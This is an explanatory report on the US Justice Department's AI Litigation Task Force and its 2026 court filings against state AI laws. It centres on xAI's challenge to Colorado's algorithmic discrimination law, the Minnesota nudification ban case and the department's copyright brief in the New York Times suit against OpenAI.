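# The US Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force in court: its 2026 actions against state AI laws

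## What the task force is and what it was told to do

The AI Litigation Task Force is a unit of the US Department of Justice set up to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026 under Executive Order 14365 (the "December 2025 order"), which President Donald Trump had signed on 11 December 2025. The main case so far is in Colorado, where the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, against the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. In November 2026 the department announced a second, larger AI task force, which according to press accounts absorbs the first.

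Congress has not passed a general law setting duties for the companies that build or use AI, though federal laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection apply to it. State legislatures have passed their own AI laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency among their subjects. Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, was one of the broadest of these laws. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. More recently, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

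Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Senators reworked the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike it. Late in the year Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his order within days. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress was still stalled and states were legislating more.

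Without an act of Congress, the federal government has to go to court to stop a state law. A state AI law is a state statute that regulates how people or companies develop, sell or use AI; Trump's order uses the phrase without defining it. Federal courts, the courts of the national government, can hear claims that a state law violates the US Constitution or conflicts with federal law. A complaint is the document in which a party states its claims against another and requests a remedy from the court. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and in these cases it would forbid state officials to enforce the law. Neither an executive order nor a complaint suspends a state law. The law stays on the books until the legislature repeals it or Congress overrides it, and officials can keep enforcing it unless a court orders them to stop or they agree to.

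### The December 2025 order

In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that fifty different state regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. His example of a law that pushes bias was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law he singled out. He wrote that the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups unequally.

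Section 2 of the order sets a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to establish a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy, and listed three grounds for doing so.

The first is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states, known as the Dormant Commerce Clause. Even where Congress has not acted, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it.

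The next ground is preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law. The order covers state laws "preempted by existing Federal regulations", so the department's lawyers have to find a federal rule already in force that conflicts with the state law or leaves no room for state regulation. This is difficult because there is no general federal AI statute.

The last ground covers laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, read this as authority to use any other legal basis the department can find, and that seems right. The word "including" precedes the whole list, so the three grounds are only examples. This breadth mattered in Colorado, where the department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny people the equal protection of the laws. The order does not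 mention that clause.

The order contains two separate tests. The task force should challenge a state law if it is inconsistent with Trump's policy, but a judge can block the law only if it is unlawful. A judge will not strike down a law just because it burdens AI companies more than the President would like. Similarly, the Attorney General's "judgment" determines which cases the department files but does not bind the court that hears them.

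Section 8 of the order covers a bill that two of Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The bill may not propose to preempt state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure, or on the state's own purchase and use of AI. Some summaries describe these exceptions as applying to the whole order, but section 3, which covers the task force, has none. As written, the order would let the task force sue over a child-safety law too, though the exceptions in section 8 are a hint that the White House would not want it to.

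A suit could also affect a state's federal grants. Section 5 of the order directs federal agencies to consider whether they may attach conditions to their discretionary grants. A state would qualify by not enacting an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy or, if it already has one, by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. These laws expressly include any law "challenged pursuant to section 3". If an agency concluded that it could impose these conditions, a state could come under financial pressure over a law that the task force had challenged but no judge had ruled on.

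### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Bondi set up the task force one day before the deadline, in a short memorandum to all Department of Justice employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Most of the memorandum quotes the order, and Bondi added the task force's structure.

The Attorney General "or my designee" chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The other members are representatives of four offices:

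- the Office of the Deputy Attorney General, who is second in command;
- the Office of the Associate Attorney General;
- the Office of the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court;
- the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's non-criminal litigation.

The Attorney General may add any other part of the department to the task force. That clause has some practical use because the Civil Rights Division, the obvious choice to handle an argument about discrimination, is not among the four. Including the Solicitor General's staff from the start would make sense if Bondi expected appeals. She set no staffing level or budget in the memorandum and named no state.

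Bondi repeated the order's language on the White House's role word for word. The task force consults "from time to time" with four of the President's advisers about which "specific State AI laws" warrant a challenge. They are the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (David Sacks, when Trump signed the order), the assistants to the President for science and technology and for economic policy, and the White House Counsel. These advisers can weigh in on the choice of targets, but the text does not give them a veto or require their approval before the task force files.

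Bondi's version of the three grounds also stops at "otherwise unlawful". It omits the words "in the Attorney General's judgment" and the order's reference to a list of state laws that the Commerce Department was to draw up. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the order still governs. But an employee who read only the memorandum would not learn that the task force was supposed to get its cases from the Commerce Department.

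Critics in both parties had already pushed back against the order, CBS News reported in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

### The Commerce Department's list

Under section 4 of the order, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws that Commerce should refer to the task force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", and laws that may force developers or deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary could also name state laws that the administration favored for promoting innovation.

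Lawyers and analysts expected Commerce to list a law and refer it to the task force, which would then sue. The law firm Baker Botts described a "sequenced process" of this kind in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, and S&P Global Market Intelligence told readers to expect a road map for the task force's litigation. The order also makes states with listed laws ineligible for part of the money left in the federal broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline for considering a national disclosure standard runs from the day the list comes out.

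Commerce missed the deadline for the list. On 22 June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that Commerce "has yet to publish" either the evaluation or the notice on broadband money, and that the Justice Department was the only agency to complete its assignment under the order on time. It is unclear whether Commerce published either document in the second half of the year.

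AI Law Wiki, in *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, nonetheless describes the list as finished. It gives 11 March as the publication date and includes Colorado's law and California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models, among the laws Commerce condemned. The Washington Legal Foundation's statement, made more than three months after that date, contradicts this. The foundation is critical of state AI regulation and would have had good reason to cite such a list if one existed. Most likely, someone mistook the deadline for the publication date.

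The missing list did not stop the task force from suing, because the order did not require a referral first. Section 3 covers state AI laws in general, "including, if appropriate," those that Commerce identifies. The Justice Department entered the Colorado case without a published list, and had little need for one because Trump had already named that law himself. The lack of a list matters more for every other state, because legislatures have had no official document to consult on whether the administration considers their laws onerous, and neither have the companies that must decide whether to spend money on complying.

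### Blanche, and a second task force

By early April 2026, Bondi's former deputy, Todd Blanche, had replaced her and was signing documents as acting Attorney General, including a memorandum on a new division for fraud cases in the Department of Justice's *Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche Issues Memorandum* (2026). He was still "acting" in a letter of 29 June in the Department of Justice's *Select Publications*, but held the full title by the end of September. The January memorandum makes the Attorney General or a designee chair of the task force, so that role presumably passed to Blanche with the office.

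There is no sign that Blanche disagrees with Bondi about regulation. *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reports that he opposes new AI laws because he thinks existing ones are enough.

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and on 6 October the Justice Department told its employees to use that term, or "SI", in most circumstances, including in court, according to *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Goudsward, 2026). The new term refers to the same technology, and it explains why the department called the body it announced on 5 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Task Force.

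Unlike the January task force, the new one targets people and organizations that misuse AI. *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (J News Network, 2026) relays the department's announcement, which lists foreign states and the actors they sponsor, transnational criminal groups, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement across the department and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the White House group. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the department's task force.

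The announcement mentions neither state AI laws nor the January task force. The evidence that the new body absorbs the old one is an internal memorandum from Blanche dated 13 October. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the memorandum's contents, relying on Dille's reporting for the trade publication Nextgov. This account is second-hand, but it gives a specific author and date. It also fits the personnel, since Woodward's office carries the vice chair of the January task force and the same official is now near the top of both bodies.

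The evidence so far suggests that the AI Litigation Task Force has been absorbed rather than abolished. Stanciuc wrote that the new task force will "take over" the unit that challenges state laws, which implies that the challenges will continue under new management. The December 2025 order calls for a task force with one responsibility, but the lawyers who carry it out now belong to a body with many others. The department has not given the new task force's staff numbers or cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its effort will go to suing states.

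The new task force's work in its first month appears to be directed at companies. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026), in coordination with the task force, issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of firms that develop, deploy or use AI. Weiss urged these firms to limit what their AI agents are authorized to do, monitor the effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Some state legislatures have asked for similar measures, but the department sees its guidance as different because it rests on laws already in force. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the department said it will not act as a "general regulator" of the technology.

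## Ways the federal government can act in court, and which it used in 2026

The Justice Department has four main ways to put its view of a state law before a federal court. It can sue the state, join someone else's lawsuit as a party (intervention), file a brief in a trial court without joining the case (a statement of interest), or file a similar brief in an appeals court (an amicus brief). In 2026 it used an intervention and a statement of interest in cases about state AI laws. There is no sign that it filed its own lawsuit against a state over an AI law.

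News stories often say that the department "backed" a company in court, which could mean any of these. The form matters most when the company loses or settles, because it determines whether the department can appeal the loss or continue the case after the settlement.

### The four forms of action

When the department brings its own suit, the United States is the plaintiff, and its lawyers choose the court, the defendants and the claims. They can ask the judge to declare the state law invalid and bar officials from enforcing it. The United States can also sue a state directly, which a company usually cannot do because states have immunity from most private lawsuits in federal court. A company that wants to block a state law instead sues the official who enforces it, which is why xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser.

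The department still needs a legal basis for its suit. It can sue when a state law conflicts with federal law, as it did in 2010 over Arizona's immigration statute. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down three of the four provisions at issue. Suits to protect people's Fourteenth Amendment rights are harder to bring. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General could not bring such a suit against a city and its officials without authority from Congress. Congress has given that authority for some subjects, including public schools, but not for AI.

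In an intervention, the department becomes a full party to a lawsuit that someone else started. It files its own complaint and controls its own claims, while the original plaintiff controls the rest. But the department has to wait for someone to sue, and that plaintiff chooses the court and the schedule.

An outsider who wants to intervene in a lawsuit ordinarily needs the judge's permission or has to show that the case threatens an interest the existing parties will not protect. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an easier route in some discrimination cases. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, the Attorney General may intervene in a suit over the denial of equal protection on account of race, color, religion, sex or national origin after certifying that the case is "of general public importance". The United States can then obtain the same relief as if it had filed the suit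 itself.

The department used this provision in Colorado, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's case summary, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI had already made an equal protection claim, so the department could add its own without facing the obstacle in the Philadelphia case. The provision would not help in a suit that rested only on free speech or interstate commerce. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote more broadly for the Washington Legal Foundation that the department had relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would face greater challenges in cases it brings alone.

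A statement of interest is much easier to file. Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, the department's lawyers may "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending lawsuit. They face no deadline and do not need the judge's permission, according to a footnote in the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in a copyright case. The United States does not become a party or make claims. Its lawyers can urge the judge to grant or deny a party's request, or just explain how they read federal law. The judge is free to disagree, but Fischer and Flynn (2026) noted in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that these statements can carry significant weight.

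The government can play a similar role in an appeal by filing an amicus ("friend of the court") brief. The federal appellate rules let the United States file one without the court's permission or the parties' consent, and the Solicitor General decides whether to do so. The brief could have a wider effect than a statement of interest, because an appeals court's published decision binds the federal trial courts in its region, while a trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges. The department could file one in a case such as xAI's appeal over a California law on training data.

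| | Own suit | Intervention | Statement of interest | Amicus brief on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the United States a party? | Yes, as plaintiff | Yes, alongside the plaintiff | No | No |
| Who controls the claims? | The department | The department controls its own claims; the plaintiff controls the rest | The parties | The parties |
| What can the department ask for? | A declaration that the law is invalid, and an injunction | The same, on its own claims | Nothing for itself, but it can support or oppose a party's request | Nothing for itself, but it can urge the court to uphold or reverse the ruling |
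| Can the department appeal? | Yes | Yes, on its own claims | No | No |
| Can it continue if a private plaintiff drops out? | There is no private plaintiff | Often, if it can show its own stake in the case | No | No |

Whether the United States is a party may also affect how many people an injunction protects. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not grant more relief than the plaintiffs need. If xAI alone won an injunction against a state law, the state might still be able to enforce the law against other companies. The United States could argue that its interest extends to the whole industry, and that only an order covering everyone would satisfy it. A judge might not accept this, but the United States must be a party to ask for such an order in its own right.

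### The record for 2026

The department's first known court filing against a state AI law was the Colorado intervention of 24 April. The department had never before intervened in a case challenging state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Fox News reported that Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, called it the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case.

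According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest on 18 August in xAI's free-speech challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. The department argued that the ban reaches further than federal law, but took no side on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case proceeded. The judge denied the injunction on 4 September, and the ban remained in effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

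The table lists the department's known filings on state AI laws up to early December 2026. An agreed stay is a pause that the parties request and a judge approves without deciding who is right.

| Date | Case | Court | State law | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | *X.AI v. Weiser* | Federal district court, Colorado | SB 24-205, on high-risk AI and algorithmic discrimination | Intervention | Agreed stay on 27 April; Colorado repealed the law in May, before any ruling on whether it was constitutional |
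| 18 August 2026 | *X.AI v. Ellison* | Federal district court, Minnesota | HF 1606, on AI "nudification" | Statement of interest | Judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 September |

The list may be incomplete. It is unlikely to omit a suit by the United States against a state over AI, because such a suit would almost certainly have made national news. A statement of interest is easier to miss, because the department can file one at any time and need not announce it. The department's copyright brief in September surprised even the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, according to Fischer and Flynn. A short filing in a less prominent case might be visible only to someone reading that court's docket.

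Both of the known cases began with a lawsuit by xAI. The department has itself sued states and local governments on other subjects. In September 2025 it began suing states for their voter registration lists, starting with Maine and Oregon, and by early 2026 it had sued more than twenty. It also sued the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department in September 2025 over delays in issuing concealed-carry permits, and that December it sued the District of Columbia over its ban on many semi-automatic rifles.

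In those cases the department could cite acts of Congress that authorize the Attorney General to sue. The Civil Rights Act of 1960 lets the Attorney General demand election records and go to court to get them. A 1994 law allows suits against law enforcement agencies that routinely violate people's rights, and the department relied on it in both gun cases. There is no equivalent law for AI, so to sue a state over an AI law, the department would have to find a conflict with some other federal law or rely on the Constitution. It would also have to show that the state law harms the United States, and not just AI companies.

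xAI had already dealt with much of this in Colorado. As a company that would have to comply with the law, it could claim a direct injury, and it had set out its constitutional claims two weeks before the department arrived. This is probably the main reason the department has joined xAI's fights instead of starting its own.

### The copyright brief in the New York Times case

On 1 September 2026 the department filed another statement of interest, this time in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It appeared to be the first time the US government had taken a position in the many copyright cases over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The brief is not part of the campaign against state AI laws, although it supports an AI company and appeals to the President's AI policy.

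The Times, a private company, is suing OpenAI under the federal Copyright Act, and the department's brief concerns the meaning of that act. The brief does not challenge any state law, and a ruling for either side would not decide whether a state AI law is valid.

The dispute is over "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The Justice Department asked the court to treat training a model and producing text with it as separate uses. It argued that training is highly "transformative" because a developer copies an article to teach the model patterns in language, whereas the Times publishes it to inform readers. It also argued that training by itself cannot replace the article in the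 market, since training reveals nothing to the public. The department accepted that some outputs, such as a reproduced article, might raise different legal questions, and said courts could judge those case by case.

Much of the brief responds to *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 decision in which a California federal judge suggested that AI models could flood the market with competing books, so that training could harm authors even if no output copied their sentences. The department replied that copyright protects an author's expression and not a whole genre, so competition from works that are not substantially similar should not count. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. By the judge's logic, the department wrote, she would have been liable to Hemingway every time she published. The example explains the distinction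 between learning and copying well, but it does not address the judge's worry about volume, because Didion could not write enough to flood the market for fiction.

Some publishers objected to the department's reasoning. Fischer and Flynn reported that Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, called it muddled. The department argued that enforcing licenses would burden AI companies, but took no position on whether a licensing system could work.

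### Which filings are the task force's?

It is not certain that the AI Litigation Task Force had a part in either of the filings on state laws, though some commentators have written as if it did. Jung wrote in his Washington Legal Foundation article that the task force "won its first legal challenge" in Colorado, but a pause that both sides requested is not a win. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, described the intervention as one of the first visible actions of "the White House's AI Litigation Task Force", but the task force belongs to the Justice Department.

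In its press release announcing the intervention, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Dhillon and Brett Shumate, the head of the Civil Division, but did not mention the task force. Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work and did not get an immediate answer.

This leaves both possibilities open. The Attorney General could have added the Civil Rights Division to the task force without announcing it, and the order's open-ended grounds leave room for an equal protection claim. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Jenner & Block, notes the omission from the press release but says the intervention "could well be a product" of Trump's directive. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the task force was involved, because the order singled out Colorado's law and would have given any division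 of the department a reason to act, including one outside the task force.

The officials' names do not show which filings are the task force's work either. Blanche, as acting Attorney General, presumably chaired the task force when the department intervened in Colorado. But the Civil Rights Act requires the Attorney General to certify every intervention of this kind, so he would have had to certify this one with or without the task force. In the Minnesota case, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the task force's vice chair, signed the department's statement, which quoted the December 2025 order's complaint about "50 discordant" state standards. This suggests the task force was involved, but Woodward's name is also on the copyright brief. If the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws, that brief cannot be its work, so his name alone does not identify a task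 force case.

The best proof that a case belonged to the task force would be a court filing, press release or internal assignment that names the task force. Sworn testimony from an official who worked on the case would also be enough. A referral from the Commerce Department would be strong evidence, but none is known for either case.

Proving that the task force was not involved would take equally direct evidence, such as records showing that the Civil Rights Division proposed the Colorado case and ran it without consulting the task force. The absence of the task force's name from the signature page is not enough, because its members hold other posts in the department and could sign under those titles.

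For now, the safest description is that the Justice Department made both filings in support of the policy that the task force exists to enforce. Which office chose the cases matters for measuring what the task force has done. If other offices were responsible for both filings, the task force may have gone almost eleven months without a known court case of its own.

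## The Colorado case from complaint to agreed stay

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 to block SB 24-205 before its start date of 30 June. Within three weeks the Justice Department had joined the suit and all the parties had agreed to a pause, which was still in force when Colorado replaced the law in May.

### What SB 24-205 required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI used in "consequential decisions", meaning those that materially affect whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident can get education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it.

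This standard was easy to meet, because a recommendation or a piece of text about a person could be enough if someone used it as a basis for the decision. If a recruiter turned down an applicant after reading a chatbot's summary of her résumé, the chatbot was probably a high-risk system. The legislature exempted systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It also exempted many everyday tools, such as spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but these lost the exemption if they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

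"Algorithmic discrimination" meant any use of AI that resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavoring people because of a protected trait. The traits included race, sex, religion, age, disability, reproductive health, veteran status and limited English proficiency. The words "or impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, a system's unequal effect on groups whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if a lender's model relied on zip codes and rejected far more Black applicants than white ones, that could have been algorithmic discrimination even if the lender never gave the model data on race. The word "unlawful" suggests that a disparity alone was not enough, but the definition did not say which disparities were unlawful.

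The legislature made an exception for systems that a company offers or uses for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could use AI to find more women to invite to apply for engineering jobs. It is less clear that the employer could use AI to favor women when choosing whom to hire, because that does not expand the pool. The Justice Department described the exception more broadly, as a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms" designed to advance diversity. The legislature also made exceptions for private clubs and for a company's own testing for bias.

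Developers, the companies that build or substantially modify AI systems, had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This duty covered only risks from a high-risk system's "intended and contracted uses". Developers also had to give their business customers documents on the system's training data, limits and bias testing, and summarize on their websites how they managed the risk of discrimination. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the businesses known to be using the system.

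Deployers, the businesses that use high-risk systems, had a similar duty of care and more paperwork. With some exceptions, they had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change. They had to tell people before using AI in a consequential decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain the main reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

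If a company met these duties and followed the attorney general's rules, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Each violation was an unfair trade practice with a $20,000 penalty, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

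The law was to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it "with reservations", including that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. In August 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser called the law "really problematic" and said it needed to be fixed. Legislators met in a special session that month but could not agree on a rewrite. *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the law's duties unchanged.

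### xAI's complaint

xAI filed its 75-page complaint in the federal district court in Denver less than twelve weeks before the new start date. It sued Weiser in his official capacity and challenged only the duties of developers, because it does not consider itself a deployer.

To sue, xAI had to show that the law would apply to it, so it argued that its own product was high-risk. It wrote that health care and legal businesses use its Grok models to help make important decisions, and that financial firms use them in deciding whether customers get refunds. xAI's consumer terms forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about other people, but its business terms do not expressly forbid this. Its argument that the law covered Grok therefore rests mostly on business customers.

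The complaint contains six claims:

- **Free speech (the duty of care):** Colorado would force xAI to change how it builds Grok and what Grok tells users.
- **Free speech (disclosures):** Colorado would force xAI to publish statements about bias that it does not want to make.
- **Regulation outside the state:** the law would apply to decisions made anywhere in the country if they affected a Colorado resident.
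- **Undue burden on interstate commerce:** the costs to the national AI industry would far exceed any benefit to Colorado.
- **Vagueness:** the law did not give companies fair notice of what they had to do, which violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- **Equal protection:** the law told companies to prevent discrimination but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

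xAI did not claim that federal law preempts SB 24-205, although it quoted at length from the December 2025 order, in which Trump names preemption as a ground for challenging state laws.

The duty-of-care claim depends on treating the design of a chatbot as speech. A developer selects the training data, shows the model examples of good answers and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every query. xAI argued that these are editorial judgments, like those courts have protected when companies design video games or social media feeds. It gave the example of an Oklahoma City developer who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player.

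xAI said it would have to retrain or restrict Grok to meet the duty of care. One technique it described is to balance a training sentence about a man who worked as an engineer with the same sentence about a woman. xAI argued that the state would then be dictating Grok's message, and that users would lose their right to receive what Grok would otherwise have told them. It also argued that the diversity exception showed Colorado was favoring one viewpoint.

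If a judge agreed that the law regulated speech based on its content, the law would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning Colorado would have to prove that it was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. xAI argued that Colorado could not prove this because other civil rights laws already ban discrimination in hiring, housing and lending.

This claim seems weaker for a hiring tool than for a chatbot's answers to political questions. Under SB 24-205, Colorado would not have told developers what their models must say about any subject. xAI claimed that every way of meeting the duty of care requires changes to the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning, but its own examples include editing the system prompt, which needs no retraining. xAI might also have reduced its duty by forbidding business customers to use Grok for consequential decisions, since the duty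 covered only intended and contracted uses. The presumption of reasonable care would also have helped, though perhaps not much, because a developer had to comply with the whole section on developers to benefit from it, and that section includes the duty of care itself.

xAI's objection to the disclosures is probably stronger. Courts are lenient when a state requires a business to include facts in its advertising, as long as the facts are uncontroversial. xAI argued that this leniency does not apply here, because explaining how it prevents "algorithmic discrimination" would mean adopting Colorado's side of a political argument about what counts as discrimination. It cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, and *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision by a federal trial court in Colorado. Neither binds the judge in this case. Colorado could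 reply that a list of the tests a company ran on its product is ordinary factual information. xAI's suggested alternative was for the state to test the models itself and publish the results.

To argue that the law was vague, xAI asked what "reasonable care" and "historical discrimination" mean, and how far back a company would have to look. Some of its questions have answers in the law. For instance, it asked whether a single consumer's report of discrimination would oblige a developer to notify the attorney general. Under the law, the duty arises when a developer discovers a problem through its own testing or receives a credible report "from a deployer", so a consumer's report would not be enough.

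xAI asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently forbid Weiser to enforce it "against xAI". It did not file a motion for a preliminary injunction with its complaint, which meant that the judge had no immediate request to rule on.

### How the Justice Department joined

The department filed its motion to intervene on 24 April, fifteen days after xAI sued. It also filed a proposed complaint and a certificate from Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day, according to the docket in *xAI v. Weiser*, an entry in Clearinghouse's public database of civil rights cases.

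The department relied on Section 902 of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2), which lets it join an equal protection case if its request is timely and the Attorney General certifies that the case is important.

Domenico had little choice once the department met these conditions, because the federal rules require a judge to admit anyone to whom Congress has given an unconditional right to intervene. He noted that xAI had made an equal protection claim and that Blanche had signed the certificate. He found the motion timely because the case was fifteen days old, Weiser's lawyer had just entered an appearance, and the first scheduling conference was almost two months away. He did not consider whether the department's arguments were right. Weiser did not concede them by leaving the motion unopposed, since he had no obvious way to keep the department out.

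The department's complaint is dated 24 April, and the docket shows no statement of interest and no filings in May. This contradicts AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), which reports that the department filed a statement of interest on 24 April and became a party on 5 May.

The department raised only equal protection claims. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it argued that SB 24-205 compelled companies to discriminate and that the law's diversity exception unlawfully favored some groups. Only xAI made the free-speech argument, although Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) attributes it to the department as well. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, published in Rocky Mountain Voice, quotes the department as writing that the law "is unconstitutional in other ways too", but the department did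 not ask the court to rule on any other grounds.

The department probably left out xAI's speech and vagueness claims because it intervened under section 902, which covers only equal protection cases. Against a state, both claims depend on the Fourteenth Amendment, so the department would probably have needed separate authority from Congress to raise them.

The section 902 route is a weaker explanation for leaving out interstate commerce, which was most likely a choice. The United States has its own interest in keeping commerce open between states, and Trump had put that ground first in his order. Section 902 does not forbid the department to add other claims once it is in a case. But a broader complaint might have drawn an objection from Weiser that Domenico would have had to rule on, while the narrow one got the department into the case within a day. The equal protection claim also suited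 the administration's wider campaign against diversity programs.

### The order of 27 April

Weiser had reason to want a pause, because a working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement for SB 24-205 in March and the legislative session was due to end in mid-May. In the motion for a pause, Weiser said he did not intend to write rules under the law or any replacement until the session was over. He also did not intend to enforce either one until the rules were finished, StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

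xAI and Weiser filed the first version of this motion on 24 April. The Justice Department, by then a party, filed a revised version for all three later that day. This suggests that xAI and Weiser had negotiated the main terms between themselves. Domenico referred both versions to Cyrus Chung, the magistrate judge who handles preliminary matters in the case, and Chung granted the revised one on Monday 27 April in a two-page *Minute Order* (2026). The order has four numbered clauses.

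**Clause 1** forbids Weiser to "initiate enforcement", which includes opening an investigation, over any violation of SB 24-205 that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's "forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction". Because the date of the violation determines whether the clause applies, the attorney general cannot wait for the ruling and then penalize a company for what it did beforehand. The 14 days run from the ruling whether xAI wins or loses.

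The clause also covers any law "replacing or amending" SB 24-205 that the legislature passed in the same session. SB 26-189, which the General Assembly passed in May, fits that description. The opening section of the act, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, repeals the part of Colorado's statutes that SB 24-205 created and enacts a new version. If legislators amend SB 26-189 in 2027, the clause will not clearly cover their changes.

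**Clause 2** requires xAI to file its motion for a preliminary injunction, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" under SB 24-205 or its replacement. Bloomberg Government read this as 28 days after either final rules or the passage of a new law. The awkward wording allows that reading, but the motion made little sense before the rules existed, and the parties do not seem to have understood the clause that way. The replacement law passed in May, and xAI had still not filed the motion by mid-November.

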